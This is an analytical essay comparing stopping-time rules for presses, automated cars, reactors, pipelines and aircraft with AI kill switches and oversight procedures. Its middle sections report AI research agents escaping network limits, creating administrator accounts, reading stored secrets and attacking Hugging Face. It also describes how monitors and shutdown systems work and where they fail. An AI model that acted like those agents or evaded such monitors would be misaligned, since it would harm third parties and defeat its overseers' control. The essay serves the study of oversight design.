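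Several recent AI laws and bills are missing from the table because they require a way to stop a system but set no time limit for stopping it.

### Limits on how fast the machine stops

A metal press closes a tool on a sheet of metal, and on any hand that is in the way. Many presses have a *light curtain*, a row of beams across the opening that signals the press to stop when something breaks a beam. The international standard ISO 13855 tells designers how far in front of the tool to put it. In the 2010 edition the formula is

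S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance and K is the speed at which a hand approaches, which the standard takes to be 2,000 millimetres per second at short range. T is the time from the broken beam until the dangerous movement ends, including the curtain's own reaction. C allows for how far fingers can reach through before the curtain detects them. The 2024 edition keeps K × T but divides the allowance into more parts.

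Suppose that a press takes 0.20 seconds to stop and its curtain takes 0.02 seconds to react. The curtain detects anything at least 14 millimetres thick, which is fine enough for C to be zero. Then

S = 2,000 × 0.22 + 0 = 440 mm

A hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 440 millimetres in 0.22 seconds, which is exactly the time the press needs to stop. The formula leaves no spare time for the fastest hand that the standard allows for, and some for any slower hand. It doesn't limit the stopping time, because a press that stops slowly is acceptable if its curtain is further away. Designers can gain time by adding distance, which Knight Capital's staff and the pilots of flight 302 could not do.

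The US federal rule for mechanical power presses, 29 CFR 1910.217, uses nearly the same formula with a hand speed of 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second. It counts only the stopping time of the press, measured when the crankshaft is about a quarter of the way round. For the press in the example, the distance is 12.6 inches (320 millimetres). A hand moving at 2 metres per second would reach the tool 0.06 seconds before the press stopped.

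The 120-millimetre gap between the two results comes mostly from the assumed hand speed, the only part of the formula that depends on people. The rest is measured on the machine and changes as the brake wears. Where operators rely on such a distance for protection, the US rule requires a monitor that automatically blocks the next stroke once the press takes too long to stop for that distance.

When a robot shares a workspace with people, designers also have to count the distance it travels before it stops. For example, a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second that needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake evenly travels 0.3 metres before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that half second. The arm therefore has to start stopping when they are 1.1 metres apart, plus allowances for reach and measurement error. ISO/TS 15066, the international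 guidance on collaborative robots, uses this method.

OpenAI published a comparable number for AI systems in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's central system for tracking research jobs, also called Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* quotes a more exact definition, which measures from when Control Room "receives an instruction to stop a job" until further progress is impossible. The 35 seconds therefore exclude any time between the decision and the instruction's arrival.

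Every job gets an identity number before it starts. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number still has permission. If somebody has ended the job, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for it. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay in stopping a job comes from a caching layer, which OpenAI needs because of the volume of requests. Presumably the software reuses a recent permission instead of checking every time, so a cancelled job can keep running until the stored permission expires. OpenAI wants to cut the delay to zero.

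If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put this critical check where the models run rather than in research code, which is scattered among teams and changes often. The system covers only research work. OpenAI says it already has other ways to take down the models that serve its customers.

The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and it measures model output, not harm. A program that an agent has already started on another machine could keep running without any new output from the model. In July, more than seven hours after OpenAI's responders began ending the runs, they were still deleting administrator accounts that agents had created. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that addresses some of these remaining problems by blocking the credentials an agent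 needs. The article gives no stopping time for it.

ISO 13855 bases a press's safety distance on how soon a hand could reach the hazard, whereas the 35 seconds follows from how OpenAI handles traffic. That time may still be short enough, depending on what the agent does during it. Hugging Face recorded 7,677 agent actions on 11 July, the busiest day of the attack, or about three every 35 seconds.

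### Minimum times for people

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and brake automatically in one motorway lane while the driver does something else. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. When the driver needs to take over, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in practice a controlled stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand starts.

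The ten-second minimum applies to the car, and a driver who takes longer breaks no rule. It prevents manufacturers from designing a car that asks the driver to take over and stops waiting after three seconds. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the gentle rate the regulation sets as a target, it needs another 160 metres. A car that gets no response therefore stops about 520 metres and 19 seconds after its first request. For an obstacle known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to make the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

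The regulation makes exceptions for situations that leave less time. The car may begin its stop immediately after a severe failure, and it has to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The car would therefore have to respond to a hazard like the one at Tempe, where the collision came 5.6 seconds after detection.

The regulation also sets time limits for cases where the driver isn't ready. The car must escalate its warning within 4 seconds of the transition demand. It must also keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement, and treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't found at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for 15 seconds before issuing the transition demand. If a driver falls asleep and the car uses all the time allowed at each step, 55 seconds can pass before it starts to stop.

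The regulation doesn't derive the ten seconds from data. On the curve fitted earlier to the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, fewer than two drivers in a thousand would need longer than that to make their first move, but drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The ten-second limit is tolerable because a car whose driver misses it makes a controlled stop instead of crashing. A stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard, so the manufacturer has reason to want the driver back sooner.

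Nuclear regulators set longer time limits. The German standard for reactor protection systems, KTA 3501, required designers to ensure that an accident would need no manual safety action during its first 30 minutes. Operators could act earlier, but the safety case couldn't depend on it. Germany closed its last power reactors in 2023, so the rule now matters mostly as a model.

The half hour runs from the start of the accident, so it includes the time before anyone notices. The limit in the UN regulation runs from the car's request for the driver to take over, which leaves out the time the car took to detect that it needed help. A half-hour rule therefore pushes designers to build automatic trips, because something has to manage the plant until the rule lets designers rely on the operators.

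The American standard on operator response times, ANS-58.8, sets longer minimum times for rarer and more severe accidents and adds time for each action the crew has to take. In Information Notice 97-78, the NRC told plant owners that they may need its approval before replacing an automatic action with an operator's or shortening the time assumed for an operator action.

The slowest Halden crew needed about 45 minutes to isolate the leak when the usual alarms were missing. A design that assumed crews would finish the job by minute 30, rather than start it then, would not have given that crew enough time. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to keep the core cool for 72 hours without any operator action. With that much time, how fast a crew responds hardly matters, but the plant then depends on valves and water tanks working as designed.

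A guaranteed minimum response time is useful only if the system can operate safely until someone responds. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct MCAS immediately. This guaranteed them almost no time, because the software kept moving the stabiliser while they worked out what was happening.

### Limits on the response itself

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time. Alerts must come "within five seconds after the relevant event". The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. It must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel "immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders.

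The regulation sets a figure for only one of the three stages, the alert, which must come within five seconds. Machines can meet that limit reliably, but the time people need to understand an alert varies with the fault, which may be why the regulation requires diagnosis only "as soon as possible". Diagnosis took most of the time at Knight Capital. Knight's monitoring tool raised no alarms at all, so an alert within five seconds would still have been a great improvement, even though the router, at about 1,500 trades a second, would have made about 7,500 trades by then.

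When the time limit starts depends on what counts as the "relevant event", which for Knight could have been the first unwanted order or the moment the account passed its $2 million limit. The kill function also applies only to unfilled orders, so Knight would still have held whatever it had already bought. The US market access rule deals with that problem more directly because it caps a firm's exposure instead of its response time.

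OpenAI's procedure for its own research comes closest to capping the time for the whole response. The company first described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, and repeated it eight days later in the technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The procedure includes two separate half-hour periods, which are easy to confuse.

The earlier half-hour is for automated monitoring. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes "after concerning activity is surfaced". It isn't clear whether activity counts as surfaced when the simplest detector flags it or only when the last investigator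 confirms it. In the first case, the investigation could use up much of the half-hour.

Human responders have the second half-hour. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive, but they may end a run sooner. If both half-hours are used in full, adding the 35 seconds of Control Room gives a little over an hour from surfacing to stop.

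#### What the default to pausing changes

Axios reported that on 27 June, on-call staff decided that a suspicious run did not need to stop. They had no rule for what to do when unsure, and the agents kept running unless someone stopped them. Under the new procedure, a run is paused when staff are unsure.

In the reliability models, a crew that runs out of time has failed. If OpenAI's responders run out of time, they are supposed to pause the run, so a slow diagnosis no longer leaves agents working indefinitely. The remaining failure is a mistake (P_c in those models) in which someone clears a real alert.

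The word "conclusively" makes that harder. Suppose that ignoring a real alert does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause. Pausing is then better whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds about 1 per cent, so responders should carry on only if they are at least 99 per cent sure it is false. Someone asked whether a run "needs to be stopped" will probably let it continue with much less certainty than that.

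The term "false positive" is ambiguous, which weakens the rule. The scanning on 27 June really happened, so on a strict reading the alert was correct and the run would have had to pause. But OpenAI's published wording doesn't rule out responders also counting real behaviour that looks harmless as a false positive, in which case the same people could reach the same decision again.

A default also needs someone to carry it out, and the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. OpenAI says it is therefore building a way to end tests automatically when the people it has paged don't respond "within a short period of time", but it doesn't specify how long that is. OpenAI also claims in the report that its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the team had responded within an hour,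 it would have had about 23 hours left to stop them. As with its other retrospective checks, OpenAI ran this one on an attack it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next attack.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, and each false alarm that responders can't clear in time interrupts an experiment. OpenAI first required the monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model.

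#### The procedure in September

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI published these numbers, an agent got past its network filtering. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but the system that should have shut the run down automatically failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

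Detection took half of the 30 minutes allowed. If responders had been paged immediately and used their full 30 minutes, the run would have ended about 45 minutes after the breach. It ended after about 2 hours and 45 minutes. Either nobody paused it in time or the pause didn't take effect, and the written limits don't show which happened. This is one incident, reported by a news site, but it is the only public case in which an outsider can compare OpenAI's stated limits with a real response.

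#### What OpenAI told Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led a group of lawmakers who wrote to OpenAI on 10 August with questions about the attack. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) dates the company's reply to 31 August. Later accounts give 2 September, the date of the follow-up letter.

OpenAI's letter to lawmakers says that engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Reuters, which reviewed the letter, also mentions closer monitoring of agents' actions and tighter limits on internet access during tests, but no 30-minute rule. Goryachev's *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (2026) attributes both the rule and the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" to the letter. The rule was already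 public by then, and The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) traces the goal to OpenAI's own report.

Goryachev distinguishes the 30 minutes allowed for checking an alert from the time for the stop itself, for which OpenAI had published no figure in early September. A company that measures only the checking may find out during an incident how long stopping takes, as OpenAI apparently did on 20 September.

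Casar called the reply insufficient. He lists questions that remain unanswered, including one about reported cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied those cases. If they happened, no time limit of this kind would have helped, because both half-hour limits need a working monitor to start them.

Monitors can also miss attacks while connected. Axios describes 40 simulated attacks that Anthropic designed to test its own monitoring. Over ten trials, the monitors never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially built, so these results are weak evidence of how often monitors miss everyday misbehaviour. But a rule that gives responders 30 minutes from the alert would have put no limit on the 20 attacks the monitors never caught, because the 30 minutes would never have started.

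### AI laws that require a stop without a time

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article sets no time limit. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

A single time limit would hardly suit every high-risk system. The category includes software that marks exams and software that helps run power grids, and a five-second stop would be pointless for the first and possibly dangerous for the second. Article 14's reference to a safe state is more useful than a number would be. On flight 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS at once but left the aircraft out of balance, which would have met a time limit but not Article 14. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties,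 so Article 14 will not bind anyone until December 2027 at the earliest.

Another part of the Act, Article 93, has applied since 2 August 2026. It lets the European Commission have providers restrict, withdraw or recall *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. Withdrawing a product from a market takes days or longer. The power covers what companies sell, so it doesn't reach a model that a company runs only for its own research. OpenAI says that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on the market, as The Next Web points out.

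A US bill is aimed more directly at stopping systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu's office presents it as a response to the attack in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), and Lieu cited the incident in support. But the published draft has a print date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. In early September the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

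The bill, which sets many deadlines, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a serious incident.

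| Duty | Time allowed | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security writes the rule requiring a shutdown ability | 90 days | The bill becomes law |
| Homeland Security publishes voluntary shutdown standards | 180 days | The bill becomes law |
| Company reports an incident | 15 days | The company becomes aware of it |
| Company stops the model after an order | None stated | – |
| Company preserves records, notifies users and confirms that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" | The order |
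| Company asks for reconsideration | 48 hours | The order |
| Homeland Security decides on that request | 5 days | The request |
| Company fixes a minor violation without penalty | 30 days | Discovery |

The stop is the only step without a deadline. "As soon as practicable" applies to the paperwork around it, but the phrase puts some indirect pressure on the stop, because a company presumably couldn't confirm a shutdown promptly without carrying one out. Penalties are up to $20 million for each day on which a company violates an order, so a company that obeyed after one hour would face much the same potential penalty as one that obeyed after twenty.

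Adding a strict time limit to the bill could cause harm that a slower stop would avoid, since a hospital or power company that relies on a model may need an hour to switch to a backup. The bill asks Homeland Security to weigh the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The department could still put a time limit into its rules or voluntary standards later.

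A company's request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend an order, and the request would count as refused if the department didn't decide within five days. OpenAI's default to pausing is similar, since the model stays off while people argue about whether it should be.

All of the bill's time limits depend on a "covered incident". One kind is an AI system's unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. For many faults, that much harm would come long after the last moment when stopping the system could be effective. Other kinds occur earlier, such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. But every kind has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not count, because it happened during a structured test.

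The bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing in a controlled environment. The agents had left their controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exclusion no longer applied. It is also unclear whether OpenAI was a covered company, because the definition depends on making the technology available to others, and OpenAI kept this model to itself. In July 2026, Homeland Security might therefore have had the power to order a shutdown, but no covered incident in which to use it.

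## Where the time went, and what a fixed limit would have changed

Existing limits cover different stages of a response, so whether one of them would have helped depends on which stage used up the time. The table lists the times from the accidents. The Tempe car and its operator have separate rows, as do OpenAI and Hugging Face, because each had its own window. D marks a figure directly from records or an official account, I marks an inference from them, and a question mark means nobody has published enough to tell.

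| Response | Window and its start | Detection | Diagnosis | Actuation | Deciding stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, software | 3.4 s from radar detection (I) | ? | 4.4 s (D) | 1.2 s, with little or no braking (D) | Diagnosis |
| Tempe, operator | 1.9 to 2.8 s from the end of the curve (I) | 2.9 s (D) | About 1 s (I) | Brakes 0.7 s after impact (D) | Detection |
| Ethiopian 302 | 3 min 21 s from the first MCAS command (I) | Within seconds (I) | Chose the cutout by 35 s (D) | 166 s, never completed (I) | Actuation |
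| Lion Air 610 | More than 8 min from the first MCAS command (I) | Within seconds (I) | Never completed (I) | Never started (I) | Diagnosis |
| Knight Capital | No single deadline; losses grew for 45 min from the open (D) | At most 5 min (I) | Up to 40 min (I) | ? | Diagnosis |
| OpenAI | About 45 days from the first confirmed forbidden internet access, 14 from the first alert (D) | A few days at most, for the early signs (I) | Wrong on 27 June, complete on 20 July (D) | Up to 10 days after the alert of 19 July (D) | Diagnosis |
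| Hugging Face | 18 h from the first data loss to loss of administrator control (D) | ? | ? | ? | Probably detection (I) |

Diagnosis, which includes choosing what to do, decided four of the seven outcomes. The Ethiopian pilots lost the aircraft at the actuation stage, although they chose the cutout switches within 35 seconds. They may not have known the cause by then. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) records both pilots saying "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor, at 05:42:54, more than two minutes after they used the switches. Even then they may only have been reading out a warning light. Knight's staff, by contrast, looked for the cause while the router kept trading. People can often stop a machine without knowing why it is going wrong, provided they know what state the stop will leave it in.

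### Four rules tested against the accidents

Suppose that one of four simple rules had applied to each system.

| Rule | Tempe | Ethiopian 302 | Knight Capital | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 1 second of a command | Met, no effect | Met, no effect | Little direct effect | No effect, since nobody gave the command in time |
| Warn a person 10 seconds ahead | Impossible | Met, no effect | Met if e-mails count, no effect | Met, no effect |
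| Stop after 30 minutes unless the alarm proves false | Too slow | Too slow | Saves everything, a third or almost nothing | Might have prevented the attack |
| Trip automatically at a preset limit | Probably prevents or softens the crash | Probably prevents the crash | Prevents most of the loss | Might have prevented the attack |

Uber's system would have met a one-second limit for disengaging the software. According to the NTSB, its operator could do so immediately by steering, braking, accelerating, pushing down a red knob on the console or unfastening her seat belt. If the rule had required the car to be stationary within a second, it could have gone no faster than about 20 mph, since full braking on that road slowed it by about 9 metres per second each second. On flight 302, the cutout switches stopped MCAS at once but left the aircraft out of trim.

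Nobody has published the time between Knight's final command and the last unwanted trade. If it was a minute, cutting it to a second would have saved about $10 million of the $458 million loss. A fixed limit could have saved more indirectly, because Knight would have had to build and test a way to halt the router, and its staff might then have used it sooner.

The car at Tempe could not have given ten seconds' warning, because at 45 mph it covered about 200 metres in that time and its long-range radar reached 180 metres. Herzberg was probably still on the median ten seconds before the crash anyway. Uber's software did alert operators early when the car was about to leave the mapped area, because it could predict that. If regulators had strictly enforced a ten-second rule, Uber could not have left emergencies to the operator at that speed, which would have been an improvement. In the other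 cases people had far more than ten seconds, but none of the warnings indicated which action to take. The Ethiopian captain's column vibrated for 76 seconds before MCAS acted, Knight's e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened, and OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the attack.

A thirty-minute limit for checking an alarm is too long to help with a car, or with an aircraft that crashed five minutes after its first stall warning. For Knight, the result depends on which alarm starts the half-hour. If it had started with the first e-mail at 8:01, Knight would have halted the router an hour before the open and lost nothing. If it had started at the open, Knight would have stopped at 10:00. At its average rate of loss, it would have lost about $305 million by then, a third less than it did. But the market data suggest that most of the unwanted trading was over by 10:00, in which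 case the limit would have saved almost nothing.

At OpenAI, the same rule would have required a pause on 27 June unless staff could show that the scanning was harmless. A pause that lasted until they understood the agents' behaviour might have protected Hugging Face. On 19 July the rule would have ended the runs by 12:33, before the agents read 956 stored secrets and five hours before OpenAI began to end the runs.

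An automatic trip does best in this test. Volvo's system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations. A trip that disabled MCAS whenever the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees would have acted more than a minute before the first nose-down command, when the sensors were already 59 degrees apart. A $300 million limit on Knight's unwanted positions would have kept its loss to around $20 million. A block on outside traffic from OpenAI's test agents could have ended the runs on 8 July, three days before Hugging Face lost data.

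The test makes automatic trips look more effective than they are, because it is easy to choose the right limit after an accident. Before its accident, Knight had a different limit, a control that kept the price of an order within 9.5 per cent of the best price on the market. The SEC pointed out that this control could not stop erroneous orders at ordinary prices, and that it did not cover orders received before the open, such as the 212 that activated Power Peg.

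### Thirty minutes to shut a pipeline

US pipeline companies and their regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), have argued in public about when a time limit should start. PHMSA's 2022 rule cites two slow responses, in which the gas company PG&E took 95 minutes and the oil pipeline company Enbridge took 18 hours. The rule requires operators of most new and fully replaced large pipelines to install valves that can isolate a rupture, and to close them as soon as practicable, at most 30 minutes after identifying the rupture.

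The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explain that the 30-minute limit starts when the operator identifies a rupture, which happens after it is notified that there might be one. An operator that took 17 hours to identify a rupture and then closed its valves in 25 minutes would meet the limit, though it might still have broken the duty to act as soon as practicable.

PHMSA's 2020 proposal was stricter about this stage. It gave operators 10 minutes from the first notification or indication to identify a rupture, and 40 minutes to close the valves (Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2020). Such a limit needs a definition of a rupture, and PHMSA's main proposed test was an unplanned change in flow or loss of pressure of at least 10 per cent within 15 minutes. The Liquid Pipeline Associations (2020), which represent the operators, asked PHMSA for a more practical definition and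 asked it to let operators set their own criteria for identifying ruptures in their written procedures.

The operators' request has some merit, since they know how flow and pressure normally vary on their own lines, and a crude threshold could produce many false alarms. But it lets the company that has to meet the deadline also decide when the deadline starts. PHMSA's rule partly makes up for this by requiring operators to contact 911 emergency call centres immediately when they learn of a *potential* rupture, before the deadline starts. A false alarm at that stage leads to a phone call instead of a shutdown.

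The rule also shows why a regulator might want a fixed limit. An operator can't promise to close a valve within 30 minutes if a worker has to drive for an hour to reach it, so the limit forces the company to provide a faster way to close it. PHMSA accepts that remotely controlled valves may not be feasible where there is no power, space or reliable communication, and it lets operators use equivalent technology that meets the same standard.

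The NTSB, which had recommended such valves, said that the rule improves safety. But the rule excludes existing pipelines and so would not have helped in the 2010 PG&E explosion at San Bruno, California, Corner reports in *NTSB responds to PHMSA's valve and rupture detection rule*. This is a weakness in the rule's coverage more than in its time limit.

### Four seconds for pilots

In developing the 737 MAX, Boeing followed an FAA guideline and assumed that pilots would respond to any failure within four seconds, according to HeraldNet's *Panel reveals Boeing memos, calls on Muilenburg to resign*.

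Boeing had reasons to doubt this. According to Fortune (2020), after a pilot took more than ten seconds in the 2012 simulator test, an employee asked by e-mail whether the company should raise the hazard's risk rating. HeraldNet reports that an internal memo from June 2018 still described the failure as catastrophic if pilots took longer than ten seconds.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA concluded that 99 crews in 100 could follow its directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, called this assumption "tragically wrong". For the assumption to hold, a typical crew would have to react in about 3 seconds if crews vary as much as in the worked example for nuclear plants, where the log standard deviation is 0.5. If they vary as widely as some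 of the simulator data suggest (0.77), it would have to react in under 2 seconds. The captain of flight 302 first trimmed after 12 seconds according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, and after 14 according to their final one.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds followed accepted certification standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Critics, including NTSB experts, argued that regulators and manufacturers needed more real-world data to support such figures. An auditor could easily have confirmed that Boeing used the accepted number, but that would not have shown whether pilots respond that fast.

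### Weighing the arguments

The windows in the first table range from 1.9 seconds to 45 days, a ratio of about two million, so no single limit could suit all of them. A limit short enough for the car would force a research lab to treat every half-understood alert as an emergency, and one long enough for the lab would be too long to prevent a car crash. A regulator can set a different limit for each kind of system, but the windows also vary within one kind. For example, Lion Air 610 had more than twice as long as flight 302 after the same fault.

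A fixed limit can also cover the wrong stage. Companies find it easiest to promise a time for actuation, because machines do most of it and engineers can measure it. Actuation was too slow in only one of the seven cases, and even there the switches worked immediately. A company could meet an actuation limit and truthfully report this without knowing how long its staff take to notice a fault.

A fixed limit does, however, let outsiders see when a company has missed it. On 20 September OpenAI's model ran for about two hours longer than the company's published procedure allowed, if staff were paged when monitoring flagged the agent. Had OpenAI promised only to act "as soon as practicable", nobody outside could have said whether the response was late. Fixed limits also work well where physics determines the shortest time available. An inspector with a stopwatch and a ruler can check whether a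 light curtain is far enough from a press.

A fixed limit works for machines, as its supporters argue, but its critics are mostly right about its use for people. A maximum time for human diagnosis is useful only if something happens when it expires, as under OpenAI's default to pausing. Otherwise, exceeding the limit only shows that people were too slow.

### Alternatives to one number

#### The shortest credible window

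Regulators could require designers to work out the shortest time a fault could plausibly leave for a response, and to show that the whole response fits within it. For MCAS, Boeing's simulations suggested ten seconds. Flight 302 had minutes, but a designer doesn't know in advance which flight will have the fault. A test pilot had needed longer than ten seconds, so under this rule Boeing could not have relied on pilots and would have had to change the software.

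A fixed limit works less well for AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents took three days from regaining internet access to obtaining Hugging Face's data, and another eleven and a half hours to run commands on its servers. A more capable model might need only an hour, and nobody can calculate a minimum time as they can for a hand or a car. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* warns that single figures hide differences among nuclear crews, and a single minimum time for AI agents would hide much larger differences among models.

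#### A cap on harm

When harm accumulates, a cap on total harm allows a delay equal to the cap divided by the rate of harm. A $20 million cap would have allowed Knight about two minutes at its average rate of loss, and about twenty minutes at a tenth of that rate. The cap in the market access rule can be set without knowing the rate in advance, so it adapts to faults that a time limit would miss.

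A fixed limit needs something to count, which can be hard to find. Money and shares are easy to count. The number of actions an agent takes is a poor measure, because most of the agent's actions at Hugging Face failed. A limit on the number of stolen passwords would come too late, since one password can be enough. A car crash does its harm in a single moment, so the limit has to apply to something before the crash, such as speed.

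#### Unannounced drills

A drill can time the whole response if staff don't know it is coming and the timing starts with the fault instead of the alarm. An exchange or a trading firm might send a harmless stream of duplicate orders to a test market, and an AI company might run an agent that tries to reach an outside address the company owns. Timing would end only when the orders had stopped, staff had dealt with any leftover positions or accounts, and the system was in a safe state.

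Drills can expose a response that usually fails, but they can't show that a response almost never fails. If 29 drills in a row succeed, managers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of responses would succeed. Showing the same for 99 per cent would take 299 successes in a row, and by then staff would be expecting the next drill.

Drills have risks too. Test data from a weekend disaster-recovery test led to Knight's $7.5 million loss in October 2011. Knight then limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist. The SEC criticised the company for changes designed only to prevent the same problem from recurring. A drill that repeats the last accident would have the same weakness.

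#### Automatic trips and false alarms

An automatic trip is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its needless stops. Knight's loss equalled about 100 trading days of revenue. If an accident of that size happened once in ten years, a trip that prevented it would pay for itself even if it needlessly shut the whole firm for up to ten days every year. A trip that stopped only one router would cost far less. This estimate leaves out customers who would have moved to a more reliable broker, and nobody at Knight could have known how often such accidents happen.

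The same calculation is harder for a car because a needless emergency stop can cause a collision from behind, which is why Uber added its one-second delay. A trip has the fewest drawbacks where stopping is harmless, and pausing a research run is nearly harmless. But a trip can also fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did on 20 September, so a company has to test both the trip and the people who back it up.

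### The stops that nobody reports

All seven rows of the first table describe responses that failed or came too late for someone. Timely stops rarely lead to inquiries, so the table can't show how often people succeed, and it probably makes human intervention look less effective than it is. It may also exaggerate the importance of diagnosis. If people catch most of the easily understood faults in time, investigators will mostly see the puzzling ones.

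Needless stops are also missing from the public record. A firm that halts a healthy system ten times a year has no accident to report, so the record covers the harm that a trip might have prevented but little of the losses trips cause. Companies could fill both gaps by logging every stop, including successful and needless ones, and timing each stage.

The Lion Air flight before the crash is the exception in these records, and we know much of what its crew did because the next flight crashed. The aircraft's recorder still held data from the earlier flight, which the NTSB used to describe how that crew handled the same fault. If engineers had replaced the faulty sensor overnight, there might be little record of the flight beyond the captain's note about disagreeing instruments and a warning light.

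Even this success is hard to interpret, because an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. Some news reports credited him with saving the flight, according to The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019). The crew who crashed had no third pilot. The Indonesian inquiry found that they were caught by surprise and dealt with the fault far less effectively than the previous crew, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. Comparing the two flights therefore can't show how much difference the extra pilot made, or how an ordinary crew of two would have done.

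Successes missing from the record can also become an excuse for an optimistic estimate. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the 737 MAX's service life if nobody corrected the fault. If that projection came from the same calculation as its figure of one crew in 100 failing to react in time, the FAA was expecting about 1,500 sensor faults over several decades, with only a small share in the four months between the directive and the crash of flight 302. One crash in that time could have been bad luck, and other crews may have coped without anyone hearing of it, but the FAA's figure would fit the record only if about a hundred crews had done so.
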